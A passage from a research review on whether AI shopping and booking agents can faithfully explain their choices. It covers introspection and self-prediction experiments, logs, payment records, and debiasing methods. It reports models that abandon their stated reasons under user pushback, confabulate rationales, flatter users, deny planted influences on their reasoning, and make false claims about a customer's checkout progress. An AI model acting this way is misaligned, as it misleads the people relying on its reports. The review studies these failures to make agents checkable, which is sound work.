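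Nine of the 15 models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 originally chose Response B and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the experimenter told the model it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B.

These rates are mostly far below those for people. In Wu's version for human volunteers, the volunteers missed 91% of the swaps. But the comparison favours the models, because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the volunteers saw only the swapped reply under a heading that said they had selected it.

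To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu reran the test with only the letter of the chosen reply left in the record. Four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models continued to object almost every time, and one became better at noticing the false statement.

Wu concludes that when models object, they are matching text and not monitoring themselves. That may be right, but it matters little to a traveller who only wants the agent to know which hotel it booked, since looking up the booking is good enough. The result matters more for the agent's reasons, because a model that can find its choice in the record may not be able to find out why it made that choice.

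Models were much easier to sway when the experimenter openly disagreed with them. Here the experimenter correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. So the same model might defend the Alder if a traveller asks "Why did you book the Alder?" but argue for the Birch if the traveller adds "I think the Birch is much better."

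The agent that ordered 72 eggs for Matt Smith also changed its explanation after he objected, but his objection gave it new information, since the list had no line for eggs. A traveller who only expresses an opinion tells the agent nothing new about why it made the booking. If the agent then changes its explanation, that is a sign that the original explanation had little basis.

### Sticking with its own answer

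Just seeing its own earlier choice can also make a model more confident in that choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final answer. The researchers showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others.

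The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average across all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Advice disagreed with the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average, when the first answer was credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Without advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. From the averages, it seems to have changed a hidden answer about 12% of the time. Seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Larger models, including GPT-4o, also tended to stick with a visible answer.

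The bottom row of the table suggests that the difference came from presenting the answer as Gemma's own. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma was no more likely to stick with it than when the answer was hidden. Gemma also wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed it about three quarters of the time.

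Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask for explanations, but their result bears on the reasons an agent gives after buying. If the agent says it is sure the Alder was the best hotel, some of that confidence may come from seeing that it booked the Alder, not from the hotel's merits. A tester could check by giving a second copy of the model the same listings without the booking and asking it to rate the hotels.

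Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stuck to its answers more when they were visible than when they were hidden, but also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its answer was hidden, contrary advice reduced its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have according to probability theory. These results don't necessarily conflict with Wu's, in which most models gave way easily. An agent may defend its purchase firmly until the traveller objects, then abandon it too readily.

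### Where do a model's reasons come from?

If the record doesn't contain the reason for a choice, the model has to get one from somewhere else, most likely from the causal theories in the human writing it learned from. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small sample of the reasons shoppers give.

Volunteers installed a browser extension and shopped on Amazon as usual for four weeks. The extension recorded what they saw and did, and at certain points it had an 8% chance of showing a question such as "What made you decide to click the subscription button?" The full data cover 692 shopping sessions by 51 people, with 604 stated reasons. One shopper about to check out explained that the product "has nice reviews and reasonable price", which an AI agent could easily have written too.

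People gave these reasons within moments of acting, which avoids the delay that Nisbett and Wilson thought caused many errors. But they gave them after the click, and nobody rearranged the page to check whether the reviews or the price had mattered. If some of these shoppers chose a product because it was at the top of the page but credited its reviews, the data would record the wrong reason. A model trained on this data would learn what shoppers say about their choices, including any mistakes.

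*OPeRA* shows that models predict real shoppers poorly, though it can't show where any particular model learned its theories. Given a person's profile and earlier actions, the best of four models, GPT-4.1, predicted the exact next action only about 22% of the time. The person's earlier reasons hardly improved that figure. Without them, GPT-4.1 became clearly worse at predicting the type of action, such as a click or a search, but two of the other models became slightly better at predicting the exact action. The part of the data from which the researchers drew their test had only 207 reasons for 5,856 actions.

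The models also tended to predict that shoppers would keep going. People left without buying in 40 of the 902 situations tested, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never predicted that anyone would leave. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that models may have a bias towards completing the purchase. A model with that bias might explain every click as a step towards buying, even when the person was only looking.

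An agent's reasons probably come from training on people's ratings as well as from human writing. Companies train models to give answers that people rate highly, which probably rewards plausible reasons. A model could learn from this to write "free cancellation" rather than "it was first on the page", whichever was true.

### Rereading and remembering

A model explaining a past purchase is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Both have access to what they chose and to a stock of good reasons for choosing such things. They can also explain a choice they didn't make, and they are unlikely to mention the order of the options.

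A shopper's memory of choosing a pair of stockings fades, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped with time. An agent's explanations don't have to become more stereotyped. If the software has kept the full trajectory, the agent can reread every page and note a year later and explain the purchase as well as it could have on the day.

This advantage depends on what the software keeps. Many systems discard old pages, and some discard the model's reasoning once it has answered. In Wu's experiment, for example, DeepSeek-R1 had to defend its choice without the private reasoning that led to it. An agent in that position may have less information about its decision than a person who answers straight away, since the person may still remember unspoken thoughts.

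A person also usually knows which choices were theirs, while a model has to rely on how they are labelled in the record. If a company replaces the model behind a shopping agent, the new model will see last month's bookings recorded as its own. If a user asks why it booked the Alder, it could reply "I chose it for its free cancellation", even though a different model made the choice.

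## Can a model report its own decision weights better than an observer could?

An agent that explains last month's booking from its record knows nothing that another reader of the record couldn't find out. But to pass Nisbett and Wilson's observer test, a report must be more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. The test is easier to run on models than on people. Researchers can choose another model, a copy of the same model or a statistical formula as the outsider, and they can set a model's preferences before asking about them.

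### One hundred buyers with random tastes

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the tastes of 100 invented buyers. Each buyer shopped for one kind of thing, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options had five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each buyer a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The buyer chooses the option with the higher weighted total, calculated as in Morris and colleagues' study of homes. If Macbeth's weight for floor area is −80 and two condos differ only in floor area, he chooses the smaller one.

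Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each buyer. Each example showed two options and the buyer's pick, but never the buyer's weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each buyer, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights the model was using. These estimates correlated with the hidden weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the buyers' tastes from the examples.

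In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. No conversation contained both a choice and a report, so a model couldn't infer its weights from its past choices. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
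| Random tastes, reports by the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Random tastes, reports by the fine-tuned model | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| The model's own tastes, before that training | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own tastes, after it | .71 | .70 |

Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one, and a model could not infer his preferences from a general theory of what buyers want. With an ordinary buyer, a model that says it values floor area will usually be right because most people like space, even if it knows nothing about its own choices. The original models, which hadn't seen the buyers' choices, served as observers with only common sense to go on, and their reports were close to worthless. The fine-tuned models did better, so they passed a version of the test that Nisbett and Bellows's readers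 had failed on three of their four judgments.

A correlation of .54 may not reflect much knowledge of exact weights, though. The correlation alone doesn't show whether a model knows how much Macbeth dislikes space or only that he dislikes it. Suppose a model reported only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, always answering 50 or −50. If the true weights were spread evenly, it would score .54 by getting the direction right for 81% of attributes, and .75 by getting it right for 93%.

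The original models were also weak observers. An outsider could watch another 50 choices per buyer and run a second regression. Since the first estimates for GPT-4o correlated .84 with the hidden weights, a second set should correlate at least .71 (.84 squared) with the first, well above the .54 for the model's own reports. In the human version of the task, Morris and colleagues did let observers see every choice, and the choosers were still more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues included no such observer. Their models' reports were more accurate than common sense alone would allow, but probably less accurate than an outsider's estimates from watching enough choices.

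### Training on accurate reports

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose to about .75. They compare this with the .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing between homes, although those people had seen no examples of correct answers.

The third experiment tested whether the benefit extended to tastes the researchers hadn't given the models. The models chose for 100 new buyers, such as Jean Valjean picking a breakfast cereal, relying on their own ideas of what each would like. Training on reports about the old buyers raised the accuracy of reports about the new ones from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o, and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

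This result is the closest to ordinary shopping, but it is harder to interpret than the first. The models' own ideas about Valjean's cereal presumably follow common sense, so a common-sense guess about the weights could be fairly accurate too. The training may have taught the models to look inward or just to guess better. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would help distinguish these explanations, but Plunkett and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also tested only choices with listed attributes.

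Other work suggests that this sort of training can do more than improve a model's guesses. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to explain their own internal workings and those of other models, and found that a model explained itself better than other models could, including more capable ones. One task was to identify which words in the input had mattered to a decision, which is close to identifying what drove it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that after a model was trained on explanations of its original behaviour, its explanations fitted its new behaviour better than the original.

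Plunkett and colleagues do not conclude that their models introspect. A model that learned to choose for Macbeth may also have learned the fact "Macbeth dislikes large condos", which it could later repeat without examining how it chooses. People can know a friend's tastes in the same way. Such a report would still help a shopper as long as the stored fact continued to match the model's choices.

### Models learn to choose before they learn to report

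Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, which anyone can download. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then tracked a 32-billion-parameter model through training. Early on, its choices correlated .82 with the tastes they were teaching it, but its reports correlated only .25 with its choices. Three times as far into training, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83, although the training included no reports. The early version would have bought Macbeth a suitable condo but described his tastes badly, so the quality of its purchases would not have revealed that its stated reasons were poor.

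To find out what had changed, the researchers switched off parts of what the model had learned, one layer at a time. Text passes through a language model's layers in order, and the later version stored the buyers' tastes five or six layers earlier than the first. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that produce the description. In support of this, a smaller model's reports became markedly more accurate when they let it learn only in its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40.

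They also tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the model. For 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, they scored how much each newly trained part contributed to each task. The similarity between the patterns of scores for the two tasks, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the preference behind a choice also produced the report. But the overlap was partial, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed sharply in accuracy.

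### Can a model predict itself?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between a model and an outside observer. They asked models to predict details of their own replies, such as what the second letter would be if asked to complete a certain sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Binder and colleagues found that, before extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. They then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model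 predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts the second letter of its answer by simulating itself, working out the answer internally and then reading off the letter. This simulation gives it an advantage over outside observers but doesn't reveal why it would answer that way. A person can likewise know that they would order the fish without knowing why.

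Self-prediction could still reveal what drove a model's choice if the model could predict what it would choose on an altered page. An agent that correctly predicted "I'd have booked the Birch if it had been at the top" would have identified list order as a reason for its choice. In the nearest test in *Looking Inward*, models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama got this right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama slightly better, at 76.5%, so the advantage of self-prediction disappeared when the question was about being swayed. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story, and a shopping trajectory is usually much longer than a one-word reply.

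Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model from another company is the wrong observer. Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o can because the two models were trained on different data. Their own observers included models that differed from the observed model only in the random numbers used to start training.

In one study, researchers tested 21 models that had not been trained in self-prediction. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities it gave to a correct sentence and an incorrect one, then asked it which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, each model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than its similarity to other models would predict. The answers did not match that closely on grammar or on a simpler task of choosing the next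 word. On grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25.

A model can do little better than a near-identical model at reporting on itself, because an answer that matches one will nearly match the other. But if models did have an advantage in reporting on themselves, less similar models should have done worse than their similarity predicted, and in the grammar test they did slightly better. The result also held for nonsense sentences, which have no correct continuation that would make all the models agree.

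These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. A shopping agent without that training is more like the models Song and colleagues tested. Some evidence does favour models without it, though. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' behaviour was easier to predict from their own explanations than from those of other models that had given the same answer. This held even for Gemma 3, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers. The other models all came from different model families, however, so a closely related model might have explained the answers just as well.

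### A stricter standard for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection:

- Privileged access: the report must depend on something inside the model that the input alone doesn't reveal.
- Second-order computation: the model must represent something about its own states, and not merely let those states affect what it writes.

Singh and colleagues found that some well-known results fail the first condition. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers labelled each sentence according to the model's internal state, showed the model some of the labels, and asked it to predict the rest. Its success seemed to show that it had access to its own internal states. But Singh and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the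 words as they enter the model, before any layer has processed them. The probe predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. When they replaced another set with labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the most common answer.

They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting information, in which a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is told that it is Rome. The model had to report how strongly it represented each answer internally. Probes given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the model or better. On one measure, Google's Gemma 3 was right 48% of the time and the probe 57%.

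In both experiments, an observer who saw only the input knew as much as the model. A shopping agent could also look self-aware while knowing no more than an observer. If it predicts that it will respond strongly to a five-star rating, anyone who sees the rating might predict the same.

Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues showed privileged access, and they call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, though they note that an outsider who could sample the model's choices could estimate its weights. They object to both experiments on the second condition, because a model could pass by simulating its answer or by recalling a stored fact about Macbeth. They are less impressed by the finding that trained models explain their own internal workings better than other models can. They argue that a model already works in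 its own internal code, while an outsider has to translate it.

The second condition matters more to a theory of mind than to a traveller. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a less demanding definition, which requires a report to be accurate and to be caused in part by the state it describes. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it couldn't have done. Gemini was most likely imitating human writers.

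In another case, Gemini judged from the predictable style of its own answer that its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the report. Anyone else could have drawn the same conclusion from the text, so the report would fail the observer test. A traveller needs only an accurate report that was caused by whatever decided the booking. If the order of the options decided it and also caused the agent to say so, it wouldn't matter to the traveller whether the agent represented its own states.

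### Reporting what is there and reporting what it did

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect a concept planted in its internal activity. While the model read the first part of a conversation, the researchers added a pattern of activity associated with a concept such as love or bread. They then stopped adding the pattern and asked the model whether it could detect a planted thought.

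By default, the model almost always answered no when asked whether a concept had been planted. Planting one raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the prompt included a text explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with a planted concept and 0.8% without one. Its default answers therefore understated what it could detect. A larger model, Llama 70B, became less accurate with the same text in its prompt, so the effect of adding such a text is hard to predict.

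The researchers could also use the model's late layers, rather than its final answer, to partly recover which of nine concepts they had planted. Under the best of 24 prompts, they recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information, which is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about three. They always missed cats and bread but identified programming almost every time.

It is unclear what prompted the "yes" answers. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on other models and added trials in which they planted no thought and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed to detect planted thoughts often reported one in these trials too. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether their model can distinguish a planted thought from an unusual prompt.

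Even a perfect score would show only that a model can report the contents of its internal state, not which of them caused its choices. Nisbett and Wilson similarly allowed that people know what they are thinking about but not always what it leads them to do. A model might correctly report that "bread" is active in its internal state while it fills a shopping basket. To report that as a cause, it would need information about whether the basket would be different without that activation.

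Tools that translate a model's internal states into English have the same limitation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* examines a method in which one copy of a model describes an internal state in words and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but a description can identify a state well enough for that without correctly describing what the state does.

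For the hotel agent, such a tool might produce "The model is attending to the Alder's free cancellation, which is why it will book the Alder." The first half may be enough to rebuild the state. The second half could be false and still earn almost the same reward, because the training doesn't check whether the state affects the booking. A reader is likely to believe both halves because they are in one fluent sentence.

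Changing the model's internal state can test the second half. In the paper's main example, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity representing Texas. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A tester could suppress the activity for free cancellation and see whether the agent still books the Alder. Until someone runs that test, the description is a hypothesis about why the agent made the booking, even if it accurately identifies what the agent had registered.

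### An agent with no such training

An ordinary shopping agent hasn't been trained to predict its own choices or report its weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested models without such training, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and durability, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

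A regression fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80% of its new ones, so the models were choosing systematically. The attribute a model named was the most influential one in the regression only 61% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the regression, which can't identify the right attribute when it predicts the wrong choice. But if the levels were evenly distributed, a model could match the regression about half the time by naming at random any attribute on which its chosen option was better.

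Freedman and Toni then gave the same options to the same model in a fresh conversation, where it scored how decisive each attribute was instead of choosing. Its highest-scoring attribute also matched the regression 61% of the time, despite a slight disadvantage: it could give its highest score to an attribute that favoured the other option. A model that had made the choice therefore showed no advantage over a copy that hadn't.

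Letting models reason first raised the match for three of the four model families in every subject, and lowered it for the fourth. For software, for example, GPT-5-mini's match rose from 62% to 77%. This is consistent with written reasoning shaping a choice as well as describing it, though the model may also have become better at naming what the regression detects.

An untrained agent's account of what it generally cares about, such as putting ratings before price, is probably right more often than chance would predict. But much of that accuracy may come from common sense about what a good shopper values, which the buyer also has. The reports that most clearly beat common sense came from models whose preferences researchers had randomized, and even those reports described what a model preferred over many choices, not what decided a single purchase.

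There is least evidence on whether models can report the influences that buyers are least likely to guess, such as list order. Plunkett and colleagues gave their models a form with five attributes to fill in, and list order wasn't one of them. Freedman and Toni showed each pair of options in both orders so that any effect of order would cancel out. A model could have passed both tests perfectly even if it couldn't report a bias towards the first option listed.

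The method of random tastes could fill this gap. Researchers could train a model to favour the first condo on the page when choosing as Macbeth and the last refrigerator when choosing as Thor, then ask it how position affects each buyer's choices. The model couldn't infer the answer from common sense, and if it answered correctly, it would have reported an effect of position, which Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers denied.

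## What makes an agent's rationale easier to trust or to check?

An agent's answer about whether list order affected a booking is hard to interpret. Although asking is the simplest approach, it may be better to compare what the agent wrote with a record, or to change how the agent chooses.

### Asking "did the order matter?"

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 direct questions of this kind in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. The models made forced choices, such as whether to save five young people or six old ones, and some prompts included a sentence favouring one side. The researchers then asked whether there had been any attempt to influence the decision and, if so, whether it had affected the choice.

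Some of the sentences backfired, making the models less likely to choose the side the sentence favoured. In 78% of 5,200 such trials, nearly all of them with GPT-5.2, the model identified the sentence but denied that it had made a difference. But when a sentence worked as intended on questions about social stereotypes, GPT-5.2 acknowledged an effect 79% of the time.

Some of those denials may have been correct. Blandfort and colleagues know that a sentence shifted the model's choices overall, but they don't know which individual choices it changed. The detergent study has the same limitation.

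Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They planted a sentence in a model's reasoning telling it to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Coca-Cola from the five most famous beverage companies. Qwen3-235B included the item more than 99% of the time without the planted sentence and only 7% or 8% of the time with it, so the sentence caused nearly all the omissions.

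When the researchers asked why the item was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason 71% of the time if it was respectable, such as concern about sugar, but only 18% of the time if it was hatred of humans. The smaller Qwen3-8B gave the planted reason 14% and 1% of the time, respectively. The models often offered other plausible reasons instead.

Models can also confess too readily. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits nobody had trained it to have, including self-promotion and inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions could be true, since models do invent citations without being trained to. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a model confessed to specific goals nobody had given it. The details of its confession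 depended largely on how the question was worded.

"Did the order matter?" is likewise a leading question. A yes is informative only if the agent says yes more often when order did matter than when it didn't. One could check this by asking the two invented agents from the Lisbon example, since order had a large effect on agent A and none on agent B. Models' general accounts of themselves are no more reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that these accounts barely predicted behaviour and tended to be flattering.

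### Checking claims against the log

An agent's claims about what happened are easier to check than its reasons. *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "journey hallucination" for a claim about a shopping session that conflicts with the event log, such as a claim that the customer has started to check out. The authors all work for Rezolve AI, which sells AI shopping software.

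In one check, software replays the log to work out what is in the cart, whether checkout has started and whether the order is complete. The model outputs its own version of these facts in a fixed format, and four rules compare the two versions. If the log contains only product views but the model's output lists the cart as not empty, the output fails the check.

Carvalho and colleagues tested four models on 90 real sessions from two merchants. Working from a summary of the session, the models were right 86% to 97% of the time when they gave an answer, and false reports of progress reached 8.5%. Letting them answer "unknown" reduced errors for most models, but they then gave a definite answer only 15% to 27% of the time. When the software gave them the facts it had worked out from the log, accuracy rose to at least 99.5%. This is a good reason to supply the facts, but it doesn't show that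 models can keep track of them, since the models were doing little more than copying.

People don't always notice such errors. In a study of 42 people recruited from the company and personal networks, 71% of those who saw a reply with a false statement about checkout judged it correct, compared with 29% of those who saw the corrected version. The error appeared in an otherwise accurate summary, which probably made it harder to spot.

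These claims concerned the customer's cart and order, but the same method could test what an agent writes about its own search. For example, the claim "I compared the cancellation terms of all three hotels" is false if the log shows the agent opened only one hotel's terms.

A rationale can pass this check and still be wrong about why the agent made its choice. The log might show that the Alder offers free cancellation, and that the agent read the terms and compared them with the other hotels'. All of this could be true even if the agent booked the Alder because it was first in the list. The log can't show what the agent would have booked if the hotels had been listed in a different order.

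Some claims can't be checked because the page doesn't contain the necessary fact. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a resort page that gives a nightly rate and says the rate includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax. An agent that books a room there and says it is "within your budget" may be guessing. The paper, whose researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants, also reports automated checks on 330 online shops. The software could work out the full price at only 18 of them. At 137 it failed because tax information was missing, and at many others it couldn't find or read a suitable page.

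### What do the new payment standards record?

de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that when an agent decides, its own record is the only one of the terms it saw. New payment standards provide stronger evidence of what the agent bought, but not of how it chose.

One of these standards is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses "mandates", digitally signed documents that nobody can alter without detection. Before the agent shops alone, the user signs an "open" mandate containing conditions. The agent later signs a "closed" one for the actual purchase. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the records contain the following:

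| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user's conditions, such as acceptable items, merchants and a budget |
| Closed checkout mandate | The final order, signed by the merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | Who receives the money, how much, and the payment method |
| Checkout receipt | Whether the order succeeded, with an order number or an error |

None of these has a field for the agent's reasons or the options it rejected. The records could prove that the traveller allowed up to $150 and that the agent paid $140 for the Alder, but they don't have to mention the Birch. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies should keep the records.

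Mastercard developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, with Google, and says it was publicly released in March 2026. According to Mastercard, it records who authorised the agent, what they asked for, and the interaction between agent and retailer that led to the purchase. Both standards will now be developed further by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on secure logins. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that disputes require answers about what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. Those answers would not show whether the agent chose a hotel just because it was the first on the page.

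*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes a fuller record, which stores the inputs, reasoning trace and outcome of every decision. It links the records using a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text:

h_i = H(c_i ‖ h_(i−1))

Here c_i is the content of decision i, h_(i−1) is the previous decision's code, and H is the function that combines the two into a new code. Changing an old record would change its code and every later one, so a company couldn't quietly substitute a better rationale after a complaint.

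This would prove what the agent wrote and when, but not whether the rationale was faithful. The stored inputs may be more useful than the stored reasoning, because a tester could use them to rerun the purchase with something changed.

### Shuffling the list and hiding the cue

One can also try to keep the order of the list from affecting the agent's choice. Allouah and colleagues found that telling the agent to ignore position isn't enough. Shuffling the list once would stop a hotel from buying the top slot, but whichever hotel landed there by chance would still have an advantage.

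A better method is to run the task with the list in several orders and pool the choices. Three orders are enough to put each of the Lisbon hotels in each place once:

- Alder, Birch, Cedar
- Birch, Cedar, Alder
- Cedar, Alder, Birch

Software can test whether list order affects an agent's choice of hotel by repeating the choice with each hotel listed first once. If the agent picks the Alder every time, its place in the list is unlikely to be the reason. If the agent always picks the first hotel, each hotel gets one vote, and the software has to break the tie or ask the traveller. The software should also save the separate choices because, as Buecheler and colleagues warned, the totals alone would make the agent look indifferent between the hotels.

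Pooling also provides an explanation that is certainly true: "The Alder won in all three orders." But this doesn't explain what the agent liked about the Alder, and pooling takes three times as many runs. It also doesn't remove influences that stay the same in every run, such as the site ticking a hotel in advance.

Software can remove some of those influences before the agent chooses. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested one way to do this, in which a model queries a copy of itself that wasn't given the biasing information. Their experiments covered discrimination and flattery but did not involve shopping.

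The first study used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. It varied the person's race and gender to create 520 prompts, and used another 65 that left out both. It measured each answer in log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), and calculated the distance from the same model's answer when race and gender were left out. The table shows the average distance.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
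| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would say if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 3.85 changes the odds of a yes by a factor of about 47. The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from those the models gave when the information was actually missing. Models don't seem able to reliably predict what they would have decided without a piece of information.

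Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer from its blinded copy. Both models usually followed it. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no special instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The models were worse at arranging this themselves. When given a tool for consulting a copy, they used it in at most 35% of cases and sometimes left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. A shopping service would therefore do better to have ordinary software remove the information.

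In the second experiment, the blinded copy read both sides of 60 disputes between the user and someone else, without knowing which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly flattering the user. But the model making the final decision could still see which side was the user's, and this may have swayed it without its knowing. Letting the blinded copy make the decision would remove this influence.

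The software could delete a sponsorship notice or untick a preselected product before a shopping agent sees the page. The notice then couldn't influence the agent, so the agent's rationale wouldn't need to mention it. The software can't remove the order of products, because every list has one, and Christian and Mazor leave order bias to future work. Hiding a cue can also remove useful information, such as a customer satisfaction label.

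### Fixing the rule before seeing the options

The traveller can also decide how to choose before anyone looks at a hotel. The traveller, or the agent on their behalf, gives each attribute a weight, and an ordinary program adds up the scores and selects the winner. Suppose cancellation terms and guest reviews each get a weight of 0.5, and the Cedar refunds everything except the first night:

- Alder = 0.5 × 1.0 for cancellation + 0.5 × 0.6 for reviews = 0.80
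- Cedar = 0.5 × 0.5 for cancellation + 0.5 × 1.0 for reviews = 0.75

If the Birch scores lower than both, the program books the Alder. The explanation "It won because of its free cancellation" is then true by construction, and anyone can check it by setting the Alder's cancellation score to zero, which lowers its total to 0.30. It matters that the weights are set first, because an agent that already favoured the Alder could otherwise choose weights that made it win.

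An agent can give a true rationale for a bad purchase if its weights are wrong. In Morris and colleagues' study, people reported their weights fairly well for homes but less well for films, so a program that used stated weights would sometimes choose things they didn't want. Stating the weights might also change what people want, as giving reasons seems to have done in Wilson and Schooler's jam study.

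The result also depends on the scores, which someone has to assign. If the Cedar's partial refund earned 0.7 instead of 0.5, the Cedar would win by 0.85 to 0.80. A model that scores the hotels after reading the whole list might give the first one a higher score because of its position, so order would again influence the choice. Having the model score each hotel in a separate conversation would prevent this.

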